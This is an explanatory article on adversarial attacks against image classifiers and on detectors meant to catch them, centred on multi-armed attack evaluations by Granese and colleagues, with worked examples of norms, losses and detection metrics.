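# Multi-armed attacks on machine-learning inputs

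## Adversarial inputs and the detectors meant to catch them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. In a multi-armed attack, the attacker can change the input in any of several ways, and the defender does not know which to expect. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) used such attacks to test detectors, which are separate models that judge whether someone has tampered with an input. Its experiments, like most in this field, concern image classifiers.

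Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that the change made to an adversarial image is often too faint for a person to notice, yet reduces a classifier's accuracy more than much larger random noise does. They also printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and ran the photographs through the classifier, which still got a large fraction of them wrong.

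### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A simple classifier might take just four pixels as input, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies the pixels by the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2 and adds the results. A positive total means "seven" and a negative one means "three". For a picture with brightnesses 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, the total is 1.0 − 0.6 + 1.2 − 1.4 = 0.2, so the classifier outputs "seven", which we'll assume is correct.

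Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by 0.03. To lower the total, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, which gives 0.47, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.73. The new total is 0.94 − 0.63 + 1.11 − 1.46 = −0.04, and the answer changes to "three". Brightening all four pixels by the same 0.03 would have raised the total to 0.26 and left the answer unchanged, so the attack depends on the direction in which each pixel changes.

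The general method uses the loss, a number that training is meant to reduce and that is high when the classifier is wrong. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. In the example, the gradient has the opposite signs to the weights, because a lower total is a worse answer for a picture of a seven. The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel and changes every pixel by the same fixed amount in that direction.

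*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why this gets worse in large images. If each pixel changes by a step of ε, the average size of a weight is m and there are n pixels, the total moves by ε × m × n, here 0.03 × 2 × 4 = 0.24. With 784 pixels and weights of the same average size, a step of about 0.00015 per pixel moves the total just as far. An 8-bit image file could not store so small a step, because its brightness levels are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. A larger image may also start from a larger total, but positive and negative contributions tend to cancel in a natural image, whereas the attacker's changes all push the total the same way.

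They tried it on logistic regression, a linear classifier much like the one above, trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after a step of 0.25 per pixel. That step is a quarter of the brightness range, which is not small, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read the altered ones easily.

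Researchers dispute how far the linear explanation applies to deep networks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved in a straight line from test images to their adversarial versions and found that the network's raw score for the attacker's chosen class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), however, reports that a clean image and its adversarial version lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the attack direction crosses more of these pieces than a random direction does. Both findings can be true, since a line with many small bends may still be nearly straight overall. But because of the bends, a gradient measured at the clean image can become inaccurate along the way, and several of the attacks below measure it again after every step.

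### Norms and budgets

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. To state it one needs a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of pixel changes into one number. Three norms matter here:

- L1 adds up the absolute sizes of the changes.
- L2 squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- L∞ takes the largest single change and ignores the rest.

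The four changes of 0.03 in the example have an L1 norm of 0.12, an L2 norm of 0.06 and an L∞ norm of 0.03.

The budget that turns up most often is ε = 8/255 in L∞. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. So 8/255, about 0.031, lets every colour value move by up to 8 of those 255 levels. (Some papers keep the old scale and simply write ε = 8.)

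Under the L∞ norm, an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.5 can turn any picture into an even grey, because no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) raised this objection to an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which no classifier could achieve against an attacker who used the budget properly.

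In L2, a budget of 0.5 is small. An image from CIFAR10, a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, or 3,072 values. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over all of them allows a change of about 0.009 per value, a little over two levels out of 255. A change of 8/255 in every value has an L2 norm of about 1.74 and an L1 norm of about 96. An ε is therefore almost meaningless without its norm and pixel scale. For the attack they used most, Granese and colleagues set budgets from 5 to 40 in L1, from 0.125 to 2 in L2 and from 0.0315 to 0.5 in L∞. The largest L∞ budget is enough to turn any image uniformly grey.

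### The attacks and the access they need

An attacker with white-box access knows the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

Most white-box attacks build on the step in the worked example. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes that step once at full size: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point within the budget, and also works for L1 and L2 budgets.

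Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. Based on these results, they conjectured, without proof, that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest change that causes an error. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that reaches zero only when the network's raw score for the wrong class is at least as high as its score for every other class. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear around the current input, moves the input by the shortest route to the boundary between classes, and repeats until the label changes.

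DeepFool's linear approximation is exact for the four-pixel classifier, and the best attack there depends on the norm. The smallest L2 change that brings the total to zero has a length of 0.047, but it moves the third pixel by 0.033. The sign step brings the total to zero by moving every pixel by 0.025, the smallest possible L∞ change, but its L2 length is 0.050.

Black-box attacks can only query the classifier. Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes square patches at random positions and keeps a change if it moves the classifier's scores in the attacker's favor. HopSkipJump estimates the direction of the gradient from the classifier's decisions on many queries. The spatial attack rotates and shifts the image by small amounts until the classifier errs. It limits the angle and shift instead of using ε, because even a slight rotation can change many pixel values.

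Black-box attacks aren't necessarily weaker than white-box attacks. Some defended networks have gradients that are little use to an attacker, a condition called gradient masking, but Square Attack doesn't use gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it can beat gradient-based white-box attacks on standard benchmarks.

*A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) also describes a middle case, grey-box attackers, who know the training data but not the classifier's internals. These attackers train a substitute classifier for the same task and create inputs that fool it, because those inputs often fool the original too.

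### Retrain the classifier, or guard it

Robust training changes the classifier itself. Mądry and colleagues defined its aim as finding the weights that minimise the average loss when an attacker makes whichever allowed change to each input maximises the loss on that input. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, then trains the classifier on the altered images with their correct labels.

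Robust training against L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 lowered a CIFAR10 network's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the robustly trained network scored only 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Its accuracy under attack also depended heavily on what the attacker knew. Under a seven-step PGD attack, it scored 50.0% when the attacker had access to the network itself, 64.2% when the attacker used a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when that copy had been trained only on clean images.

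A detector inspects each input and flags any that appear to have been tampered with, so that the system can refuse them or pass them to a person. This is easier than robust training because the defence only has to recognise that a picture has been tampered with, not label it correctly. It also leaves the classifier unchanged, which suits a defender who cannot retrain anything. Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024) study an extreme case in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, where the defender has no access to the classifier and no data, and must rely on ready-made detectors from a third party. However, a detector will also flag some untampered inputs, and it is itself a model that an attacker can fool, especially with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

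### What the detectors measure

Five detectors recur in this literature, and each is based on a guess about how tampering changes an image. Three are supervised, meaning they learn from both clean and attacked examples.

Natural scene statistics (NSS) uses the image's pixels. In real photographs, the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies in regular statistical patterns, which adversarial changes disturb. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the activations in the classifier's hidden layers. It estimates how many independent directions the data seem to fill around an input, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. KD-BU combines kernel density, which is high when the input's activations in the last hidden layer fall where clean data are plentiful, with Bayesian uncertainty, which is high when the network's prediction is unstable. Adversarial examples are expected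 to have low density and high uncertainty.

A supervised detector learns from attacked examples, so its developers must choose an attack to generate them. Granese and colleagues trained all three detectors on PGD in L∞ at ε = 0.03125, almost exactly 8/255, and then tested them on all the other attacks as well.

Unsupervised detectors need only clean images. Feature squeezing simplifies the input, such as by reducing its colour levels or smoothing it, and compares the classifier's predictions before and after. The predictions should be similar for a clean image, but squeezing may remove a fragile adversarial change and so alter the prediction. MagNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, trained only on clean images. It measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original and how much the classifier's predictions for the two differ. Neither method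 requires knowing the attack in advance, but both rely on the attack leaving the kind of trace they measure.

### Two numbers for judging a detector

Detectors usually give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold set by the user. Suppose a detector gives five attacked inputs scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.35, and five clean inputs scores of 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

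AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one. Five attacked and five clean inputs give 25 pairs to compare. The top four attacked inputs score higher than every clean input, which accounts for 20 pairs, and the one at 0.35 scores higher than three clean inputs, so AUROC is 23/25, or 92%. A detector that guessed at random would get about 50%.

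The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. FPR at 95% TPR is the FPR when the threshold is set to catch at least 95% of attacked inputs. With only five attacked inputs, the detector has to catch all five, so the threshold must come down to 0.35. The detector then also flags the clean inputs at 0.60 and 0.40, so FPR at 95% TPR is 2/5, or 40%. If the attacker lowered the last attacked input's score from 0.35 to 0.05, AUROC would fall only to 80%, but FPR at 95% TPR would jump to 100%.

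In 2022 tests by Granese and colleagues on CIFAR10, feature squeezing reached an average AUROC of 92.8% against L1 attacks that used the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but its false positive rate was 25.1% when the threshold was set to catch 95% of attacks. If one image in a thousand were an attack, a defender using that threshold would face about 250 false alarms for every attack.

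## What the attacker may choose and what each side knows

In a multi-armed attack, the attacker has several arms and may use any or all of them on the same input. An arm is a method of altering an input, defined by an algorithm, a loss to maximize, a norm and a budget. PGD with the cross-entropy loss and a budget of 8/255 in L∞ is one arm, and doubling the budget gives another. A single-armed attack uses one fixed arm.

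Developers had mostly tested their detectors against single-armed attacks, and in 2022 Granese and colleagues objected that with only one attack, the developer knows, at least implicitly, what the detector has to catch. The detector's score therefore tends to be too high. Comparisons between detectors can also be unfair, because one of them may happen to suit the chosen attack.

### Three attackers under one name

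An attacker who may use "any or all" of the arms might pick one for each input, try every arm until one succeeds, or combine several kinds of noise in a single input. Researchers switch between these meanings with little warning. In 2023, Granese and colleagues used "multi-armed" and "simultaneous" as synonyms and wrote of perturbing an input with several strategies at once, which sounds like combining noise. In their experiments, however, they applied each arm separately to the same clean image, producing one altered copy per arm. In their formal model, the attacker picks just one arm.

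Granese and colleagues keep this attacker, who sends on one altered copy of each input, in their 2024 formal model. The description fits someone with a single try, such as a person who tampers with camera frames as they pass and can't resend them. It could also fit thousands of people attacking a public service, each with whatever tool they happened to download, who together would look like one attacker who keeps changing arms.

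The 2022 test fits a different attacker, one who can resubmit, such as someone who uploads a banned picture to a site and tries another version each time the filter refuses one. Granese and colleagues applied every arm in a group to the same clean image and threw away the copies that failed to fool the classifier. If even one of the remaining copies got past the detector, they counted the image as a miss. Throwing away the failed copies is realistic too, since an attacker who has the classifier's weights can check which copies fool it before sending any.

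All the arms in a group share a norm and a budget, so this attacker chooses only the algorithm and the loss. Suppose a detector misses 10% of the copies from each arm in the largest group, which has 13 arms. An attacker who sends one copy evades it 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, an attacker who sends all 13 evades it at least once about 75% of the time (1 − 0.9¹³). The misses probably aren't independent, because a picture that hides one kind of noise well may hide others too. If the detector missed all 13 copies of 10% of the pictures and none of the rest, the figure would stay at 10%.

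Results for NSS, the detector that uses pixel statistics, show how much the choice of attacker can matter. Granese and colleagues trained it on PGD attacks and tested it on CIFAR10 images with 13 arms, all with an L∞ budget of 0.125. Twelve of the arms were versions of PGD, BIM and FGSM, and NSS had an AUROC of at least 99.3% against each of them alone. Against the thirteenth, Square Attack, its AUROC was 9.4%. If the attacker picked an arm at random for each image, the AUROC would be about 93%, assuming that every arm fools the classifier equally often. When the attacker tried all 13 arms on each image, the AUROC was 9.4%, the same as against Square Attack alone.

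AutoAttack, a suite of attacks for testing robust classifiers, needs only one of its attacks to fool the classifier on an image, so further successes on that image don't matter. Granese and colleagues contrast this with testing a detector, which has to catch every altered copy of the image that fools the classifier.

The 2022 test assumes that the attacker does not know the detector, yet it scores the detector as if the attacker always finds the copy that the detector misses. With a single try, an attacker who knew nothing about the detector could only do that by luck. The two assumptions are consistent if the attacker can resubmit and see what the detector refuses, or if the score is read as a lower bound on how well the detector will do against those arms. The scoring also ignores earlier refusals. If a site has just refused twelve nearly identical pictures from one account, its operators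 could block the account before the thirteenth arrives.

Combined noise puts several kinds of change into a single altered input. The four-pixel classifier with weights 2, −1, 3 and −2 correctly labels the picture with a total of 0.2 as "seven". One arm changes every pixel by 0.02 and lowers the total to 0.04. Another changes only the third pixel, by 0.05, and lowers the total to 0.05. The classifier still labels both copies "seven", so a tester following the 2022 rules would discard them. But when both changes are made to the same picture, the total falls to −0.11 and the classifier labels it "three".

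The combination succeeds here because the attacker has two budgets, one for each arm. The third pixel has moved by 0.07, more than either arm allows. If the attacker could make only half of each change, the total would fall to 0.045, which is no better than using the arms separately. A deep network isn't linear, so combining the arms under a shared budget might help there. Anyone who tests combined noise therefore has to state whether the arms share a budget or each gets its own.

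Combined noise suits an attacker who has one try and can make any change to a picture that a person won't notice, such as tilting it slightly and adding faint noise. The 2024 model covers this attacker only if the combination is added to its list as a separate arm.

### The threat model of 2024

Granese and colleagues borrow their setting from communications, where an attacker may intercept a signal before it reaches its destination. In their case the signal is an input, and its destination is the target classifier, meaning the one under attack. The attacker can't alter the classifier, only what reaches it. For each input, the model runs as follows:

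1. The attacker intercepts the input x on its way to the classifier and alters it with a fixed probability p.
2. If the attacker alters it, they choose an arm k from a countable set of strategies.
3. The arm searches for the altered input that raises its loss the most within the budget: x′ = arg max ℓ(x′, x; θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε, where θ stands for the classifier's weights.
4. The classifier receives x′, or the original x if the attacker left it alone, and the defender has to judge which it was.

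The usual scores, AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR, don't depend on the attack probability p because they treat attacked and clean inputs separately. The share of alarms that are false does depend on p, but the defender in this model doesn't know p and has no data from which to estimate it.

A fixed p also means that the attacker chooses at random which inputs to alter. A real attacker would more likely alter only the inputs that matter to them, such as their own face at a checkpoint. If those inputs are unusually hard for the detector, its average performance will overstate how well it does on them.

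Granese and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses an arm uniformly at random "for the sake of simplicity". This requires a finite set of strategies, because the items on an infinite list cannot all have the same positive probability. The assumption makes little difference to the theory, since a few lines later the attacker selects "an arbitrary strategy", and the defence they derive guards against the worst arm, however likely each arm is. But the attacker's preferences do affect any average over arms. The 93% for NSS, for example, would fall towards 9.4% as the attacker came to prefer Square Attack.

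There is a larger gap between the theory and the main experiments of 2024. In the theory, the attacker sends one altered input, and the defence is optimal, in a specific mathematical sense, for judging that input. But when Granese and colleagues compare this defence with NSS, they mostly score both by the 2022 rule, under which a detector has to catch every successful copy of an image. A defence that is optimal for judging a single copy may not be optimal under this stricter rule, so the proof doesn't apply to those scores.

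### The link to slot machines

Granese and colleagues describe the multi-armed attack as a variation of the multi-armed bandit, a classic problem in probability theory. A gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull gives information only about the machine pulled. The gambler has to divide a limited number of pulls between exploration (trying machines to learn how well they pay) and exploitation (playing the one that has paid best so far).

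In the comparison, the attacker is the gambler, each attack strategy is an arm and each input is a round. But this attacker plays all the arms in every round, and that removes the problem. A gambler who could pull every lever each time would have nothing to explore. The attacker doesn't even need to play a round to learn whether an arm fools the classifier, because anyone with the weights can work that out in advance. So the comparison explains the name but not much else, and the methods that mathematicians have developed for bandits don't carry over. (The word "regret" appears in both settings, but in the 2024 derivation it measures how far one probability distribution is from others, rather than a gambler's lost winnings.)

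In the 2024 model, the attacker never learns whether the detector refused an input. If the attacker learned only that and had a limited number of tries, finding the arm that the detector misses would be a true bandit problem. This might not take long. Against NSS in the example above, an attacker who tried the 13 arms in random order would reach Square Attack on the seventh try on average, and could then use it on every later image.

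### Who knows what

In the 2024 setting, a third party supplies the defender's detectors. The detectors in the experiments take as input the classifier's logits, the raw scores for each class before they are converted to probabilities.

| | Attacker | Defender | Third party that built the detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's weights | Knows them | Does not know them | Needs them to make PGD attacks for training |
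| Classifier's logits | Can compute them for any input | Feeds them to the detectors for each incoming input | Has them for the training images |
| Data | Has the intercepted input | Has no training data | Has clean and attacked images |
| Power to change the classifier | None | None | Not needed |
| Arm in use | Chooses it | Does not know it | Has to guess it in advance |
| Detectors | Knows nothing about them | Can run and combine them, but not retrain them | Builds and trains them |

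The attacker can fit the noise to this particular classifier and choose an arm that suits it. The defender has to judge the result without knowing the arm. NSS scores separate clean images from attacked ones under both Square Attack and PGD, but in opposite directions, so the defender can't tell which way to read them. Against Square Attack, NSS has an AUROC of 9.4%, which means that it usually gives the clean image the higher, more suspicious score. A defender who knew that every attack was a Square Attack could reverse the scores and get an AUROC of 90.6%. Reversing them against PGD would turn an AUROC above 99% into one below 1%.

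Square Attack is also a black-box attack, so in this example the attacker's choice of arm does more harm than white-box access. Keeping the classifier's weights secret therefore may not remove the threat. Granese and colleagues included several black-box attacks in their experiments "for completeness", although their formal model covers only white-box strategies.

The defender can be uncertain about the arm to two degrees. In the setting for which Granese and colleagues prove their method optimal, the pool (the set of detectors that the defender can combine) contains an effective detector for every arm, but the defender does not know which arm is in use. In their tests under the 2022 rules, the attacker also uses arms that none of the detectors were trained on. This is much worse for the defender and probably more common, since attackers can invent new arms after the detectors are finished.

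The attacker knows nothing about the detectors, which gives the defender an advantage on this point. The attacker optimises the noise against the classifier alone and makes no effort to hide the traces that a detector looks for. Keeping the detectors secret matters a lot, because attackers who knew them did far more damage in trials that Granese and colleagues report in an appendix.

The secrecy of the detectors is hard to reconcile with the rest of the setting. The defender uses ready-made detectors, many of them from published research that the attacker can also read. A trained detector's weights might remain private even when its design is public, but an attacker who has the classifier's weights and some suitable images could train similar detectors and test attacks on them.

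Granese and colleagues answer that an attacker could fool the combination only with complete access to every detector and up-to-date knowledge of which ones are in the pool, since the defender can always add another. They expect this to require a lot of resources, perhaps too many to be practical, but leave the question to future work. Their argument is stronger for a defender who keeps changing the pool than for one who installs four published detectors and leaves them alone.

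### Detectors that need the classifier

Granese and colleagues write that the defender has no access to the target classifier, but the detectors in their pool need its logits (the raw scores it outputs). Both statements can be true if "access" means the ability to look inside the classifier or change it. On that reading, the defender receives the logits for each input but can't retrain the classifier or certify it (prove that no change below a certain size will alter its answer). A company that buys a sealed classifier might be in this position, provided that the product outputs logits and not only a label.

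The five older detectors differ in how much access they need, and a defender should check this before choosing any of them:

- NSS looks only at the pixels and needs nothing from the classifier.
- MagNet can compare an image with its rebuilt version without the classifier, but its other check compares the classifier's predictions for the two.
- Feature squeezing has to run the classifier again on simplified versions of the image.
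- LID and KD-BU read the activations in the hidden layers, which a sealed product would not reveal.

If "no access" meant no contact with the classifier at all, only NSS and half of MagNet would qualify, which would exclude the 2024 logit-based pool.

Training the four detectors took far more access than running them. Each is a small network that learned to tell clean CIFAR10 images from images altered by PGD in L∞ with a budget of 0.125, using a different loss for each detector. PGD needs the classifier's gradients, so whoever prepares the attacks needs its weights, as well as images to alter. The method is "zero-shot" in the sense that the defender needs no data to combine the detectors, but the system still depends on a third party having used knowledge that the defender lacks. A third party without the weights could attack a substitute classifier instead, although its detectors would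 then learn from another network's logits.

The third party's choices also matter a great deal, and the defender cannot check them. Granese and colleagues varied the budget of the PGD attacks used in training and measured the combined detector's AUROC on CIFAR10 for each budget. The table gives results for two of the attacks they tested.

| Budget of the training attacks (L∞) | AUROC against DeepFool | AUROC against 12 arms with a budget of 0.5 in L∞ |
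|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 91.0% | 58.3% |
| 0.125 | 81.6% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 56.2% | 91.3% |

Of these, the detectors trained on faint noise did best against DeepFool, which looks for small changes, and worst against heavy noise. A defender with a few attacked images could measure this and choose a pool accordingly, but the defender in the 2024 model has none, so they can't tell which pool is suitable.

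Even with a good pool, a defender without data has trouble setting the alarm's threshold. Testers need attacked images to find the threshold that catches 95% of attacks, so this defender can find neither that threshold nor its false positive rate. Clean images alone would be enough to control false alarms, since the defender could set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of them.

### How realistic the assumptions are

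The case for the multi-armed attacker began as a criticism of existing tests. In the Rennes seminar talk *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks*, Granese argued that testing with one known attack does not necessarily account for real-life threats. This is hard to dispute, since attackers have no reason to reveal which arm they will use and the tools for many arms are public.

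In 2023, Granese and colleagues called the multi-armed attack "a more realistic and likely scenario" than an adaptive attack. They reasoned that an adaptive attacker needs inside information, such as the loss function that the defence optimises, while a multi-armed attacker can do serious damage with well-known attacks and no knowledge of the detector. This is a good reason to run the multi-armed test, but it doesn't show that adaptive attackers are rare, especially if the defender's detectors come from published work. They also assume that the multi-armed attacker has white-box access to the classifier, which is itself a good deal of inside information.

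Granese and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions drastically limit what the defender can do, but they consider these assumptions realistic because the literature offers many ready-made detectors that are effective against at least one of the attacker's strategies. This supports the idea that a defender could assemble a pool of detectors. It does not explain why the defender would have no data, or why the attacker would know the classifier's weights when the defender doesn't. The defender could download the weights too if they were public, and the attacker must have stolen them or extracted them from a device if they were private.

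This could happen if the operator of a security camera has no right to open its software, but an attacker ignores the contract and takes one apart. Most organisations that run a classifier, however, could save some of the images that pass through it. In the seminar abstract, Granese made the weaker assumption that the detectors are "possibly provided by a third party", which allows for defenders who train their own.

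## Choosing the attacks for the test

Anyone who tests a detector against a multi-armed attacker has to choose the attacker's arms. Combining three algorithms, four losses and six budgets already gives 72 arms under a single norm. In 2024, Granese and colleagues used 134 arms on each dataset.

The loss matters as much as the algorithm because it determines how an attack changes the image. PGD and BIM differ mainly in their starting point, so with the same loss they tend to produce similar images. With a different loss, the same algorithm can produce a very different image. In 2022, Granese and colleagues ran PGD with an L2 budget of 2, and feature squeezing had an FPR at 95% TPR of 3.6% with one of the losses below and 68.0% with another.

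### Four losses

A classifier outputs a list of probabilities, one for each class. In the formulas below, p is the output for the clean image, q is the output for the altered image, y is the true class, and logarithms are natural.

- Adversarial cross-entropy (ACE) is −log q_y. It rises as the true class becomes less probable.
- The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It measures how far the output has moved from the clean one.
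- The Fisher-Rao distance (FR) is 2 arccos(Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)). It also measures how far the output has moved, but it can't exceed π.
- Gini impurity is 1 − √(Σ qᵢ²). It is highest when all classes are equally probable. (The usual definition has no square root, but it ranks outputs in the same order.)

ACE is the traditional choice for attacks. Researchers had used the other three to train robust classifiers or to spot wrong answers, but Granese and colleagues believed they were the first to test detectors with attacks built on those three.

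Suppose a three-class classifier gives a clean image the probabilities (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), with the true class first. One altered copy, A, changes the output to (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), and another, B, changes it to (0.33, 0.34, 0.33). Both fool the classifier, because the second class now has the highest probability. But A produces a fairly confident error, while B produces almost a three-way tie.

| Loss | Clean image | Copy A | Copy B |
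|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.22 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| KL | 0 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| FR | 0 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Gini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

An attacker who maximises ACE would choose A, because ACE depends only on the true class's probability, which is lower in A. An attacker who maximises Gini would choose B, because its probabilities are more even. With a larger budget, the outputs of the two attacks would differ more. An output of (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) has an ACE of 3.91, but its Gini impurity is only 0.04, which is lower than the clean image's. Maximising ACE therefore leads to confident errors, while maximising Gini leads to outputs where the classifier is least certain.

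KL and FR are also higher for A. If the classifier is certain about the clean image, so that p = (1, 0, 0), KL becomes −log q_y, which is ACE. FR becomes 2 arccos √q_y, which also rises as q_y falls. All three losses then rank all outputs in the same order. Networks are often nearly certain about clean images, so ACE, KL and FR overlap a great deal, and Gini adds more variety than either KL or FR.

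Even so, these three losses don't work equally well in a search. KL and FR compare the altered image's output with the clean image's, so both are zero, their minimum, at the clean image. The gradient of KL is also zero there, so the attack has no direction to follow. PGD's random start avoids this problem, but FGSM and BIM start from the clean image. A tester who combines either of them with KL should add a little random noise first, or rounding errors alone will determine the direction of the first step.

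### An experiment with two clouds of points

In 2022, Granese and colleagues illustrated the effect of the loss with a two-dimensional example. They drew 300 points from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on (1, 1) and 300 from one centred on (−1, −1), both with a standard deviation of 1. They trained a small neural network on 70% of the points to separate the two classes, then attacked it with PGD using either ACE or Gini. For each loss, they chose a budget that lowered the network's accuracy to 50%. The ACE attack moved points into the other class's region, while the Gini attack tended to move them to where the network was most uncertain.

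The detector was a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a standard classifier that can draw curved boundaries. It was trained on clean points and points from one attack, then tested on both attacks. Another version was trained on both attacks together.

| Attack used to train the detector | Accuracy when tested on ACE | Accuracy when tested on Gini |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 71% | 62% |
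| Gini | 63% | 87% |
| Both | 66.3% | 79.8% |

Switching the loss lowered the ACE-trained detector's score by 9 points and the Gini-trained detector's by 24. Training on both attacks gave the best worst-case result, 66.3%, which is the relevant figure if the attacker can choose the loss. Averaged over the two attacks, however, the detector trained on both scored about 73%, compared with 75% for the one trained only on Gini.

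The experiment changed the attack budget as well as the loss. The L∞ budget was 1.2 for ACE and 5 for Gini, although the centres of the two classes are only 2 apart in each coordinate, so some of the fall in accuracy could come from the difference in budget. The detector's training and test data also came from only 180 clean points and their altered copies, so a gap of three or four percentage points could be chance. But the experiment does show why a detector might learn to recognise the results of one loss and miss those of another.

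### The 134 altered copies

For the tests on real images in 2024, Granese and colleagues used CIFAR10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They applied every arm to each dataset separately, producing 134 altered copies of each. The 10,000 test images in CIFAR10 therefore produced 1.34 million altered images before any were thrown out.

The table shows how they grouped the arms by norm and budget. The attacker in the test can't mix arms from different groups.

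| Norm | Budgets | Arms in each group | Altered copies of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40 | PGD with four losses (4 arms) | 28 |
| L2 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.3125, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | PGD with four losses (4 arms) | 28 |
| L2 | Separate settings | CW, HopSkipJump and DeepFool, each in its own group | 3 |
| L∞ | 0.03125, 0.0625, 0.25, 0.5 | PGD, FGSM and BIM with four losses each (12 arms) | 48 |
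| L∞ | 0.125 | The same 12, plus Square Attack (13 arms) | 13 |
| L∞ | 0.3125 | The same 12, plus CW (13 arms) | 13 |
| None | Rotation up to 30°, shift up to 8 pixels | Spatial attack (1 arm) | 1 |

There are 24 groups. The 2022 tests on MNIST put Square Attack and CW, at a budget of 0.3125, in one group of 14.

Grouping the arms by norm and budget lets the tester see which limit a detector can't handle. If every arm were in one large group, a low score could come from faint noise, heavy noise or a rotation, and the tester would have to check each arm to find out which. The drawback is that real attackers aren't limited to one group. An attacker who can try faint L∞ noise and then a slight rotation is stronger than any of the 24 attackers in this test.

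The groups also differ greatly in size, which makes it hard to compare norms. In the 2022 results, Granese and colleagues found L∞ attacks harder to detect than the others and attributed this to the number of L∞ attacks tested at once. Each L∞ group gives the attacker at least 12 chances to get past the detector, while a PGD group in L1 or L2 gives four. To learn whether L∞ noise is inherently harder to detect, a tester would have to compare groups of equal size, such as PGD with the same four losses under each norm.

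### Why failed attacks are thrown out

The copies that Granese and colleagues threw out, those that the classifier still labelled correctly, do the attacker no good. It is also hard to say what a detector should do with such a copy. An alarm would be correct in one sense, since someone has tampered with the image, but it would also be an alarm about a harmless input. (An operator who wants early warning of an attack might still care about failed attempts, and would need a different test.)

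How many copies survive depends on the loss. For PGD on CIFAR10 with an L1 budget of 40, ACE fooled the classifier on 95% of images, Gini on 70%, KL on 62% and FR on 54%. Granese and colleagues weren't surprised that ACE came first, because the classifier had been trained with cross-entropy. Maximising Gini doesn't necessarily push an image across the decision boundary. For example, an output of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) has almost exactly the same Gini impurity as copy B, but the classifier still gets the right answer.

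Because each arm fails on different images, discarding failed attacks also changes which images are in the test. Suppose one arm fools the classifier on 50 of 100 images and the detector misses 20 of them, a miss rate of 40%. A second arm fools the classifier on all 100, and the detector catches all 100. Against both arms together, the detector misses 20 images out of 100, or 20%. The detector looks better against both arms than against the first alone, even though the attacker has only gained options. Granese and colleagues point out that this happens in some of their own results. A tester can avoid it by comparing arms only on images where all of them succeed, but this makes the test smaller.

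At low budgets, there may be very few successful attacks to test a detector on. On MNIST with an L2 budget of 0.125, each of the four PGD attacks succeeded on about 1% of digits, so any detector score for those digits is close to meaningless. A classifier that mislabels 1% of clean digits would give the same success rate with no attack, unless the tester first removes the digits it already gets wrong.

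The success rates are also a check on the attacks. DeepFool is supposed to keep going until the label changes, but it succeeded on 97% of MNIST digits and only 48% of CIFAR10 images. HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 99% on MNIST to 41% on CIFAR10. Rates this low on an undefended classifier suggest that the attack stopped too early or had unsuitable settings, so a tester should find out why before using the results.

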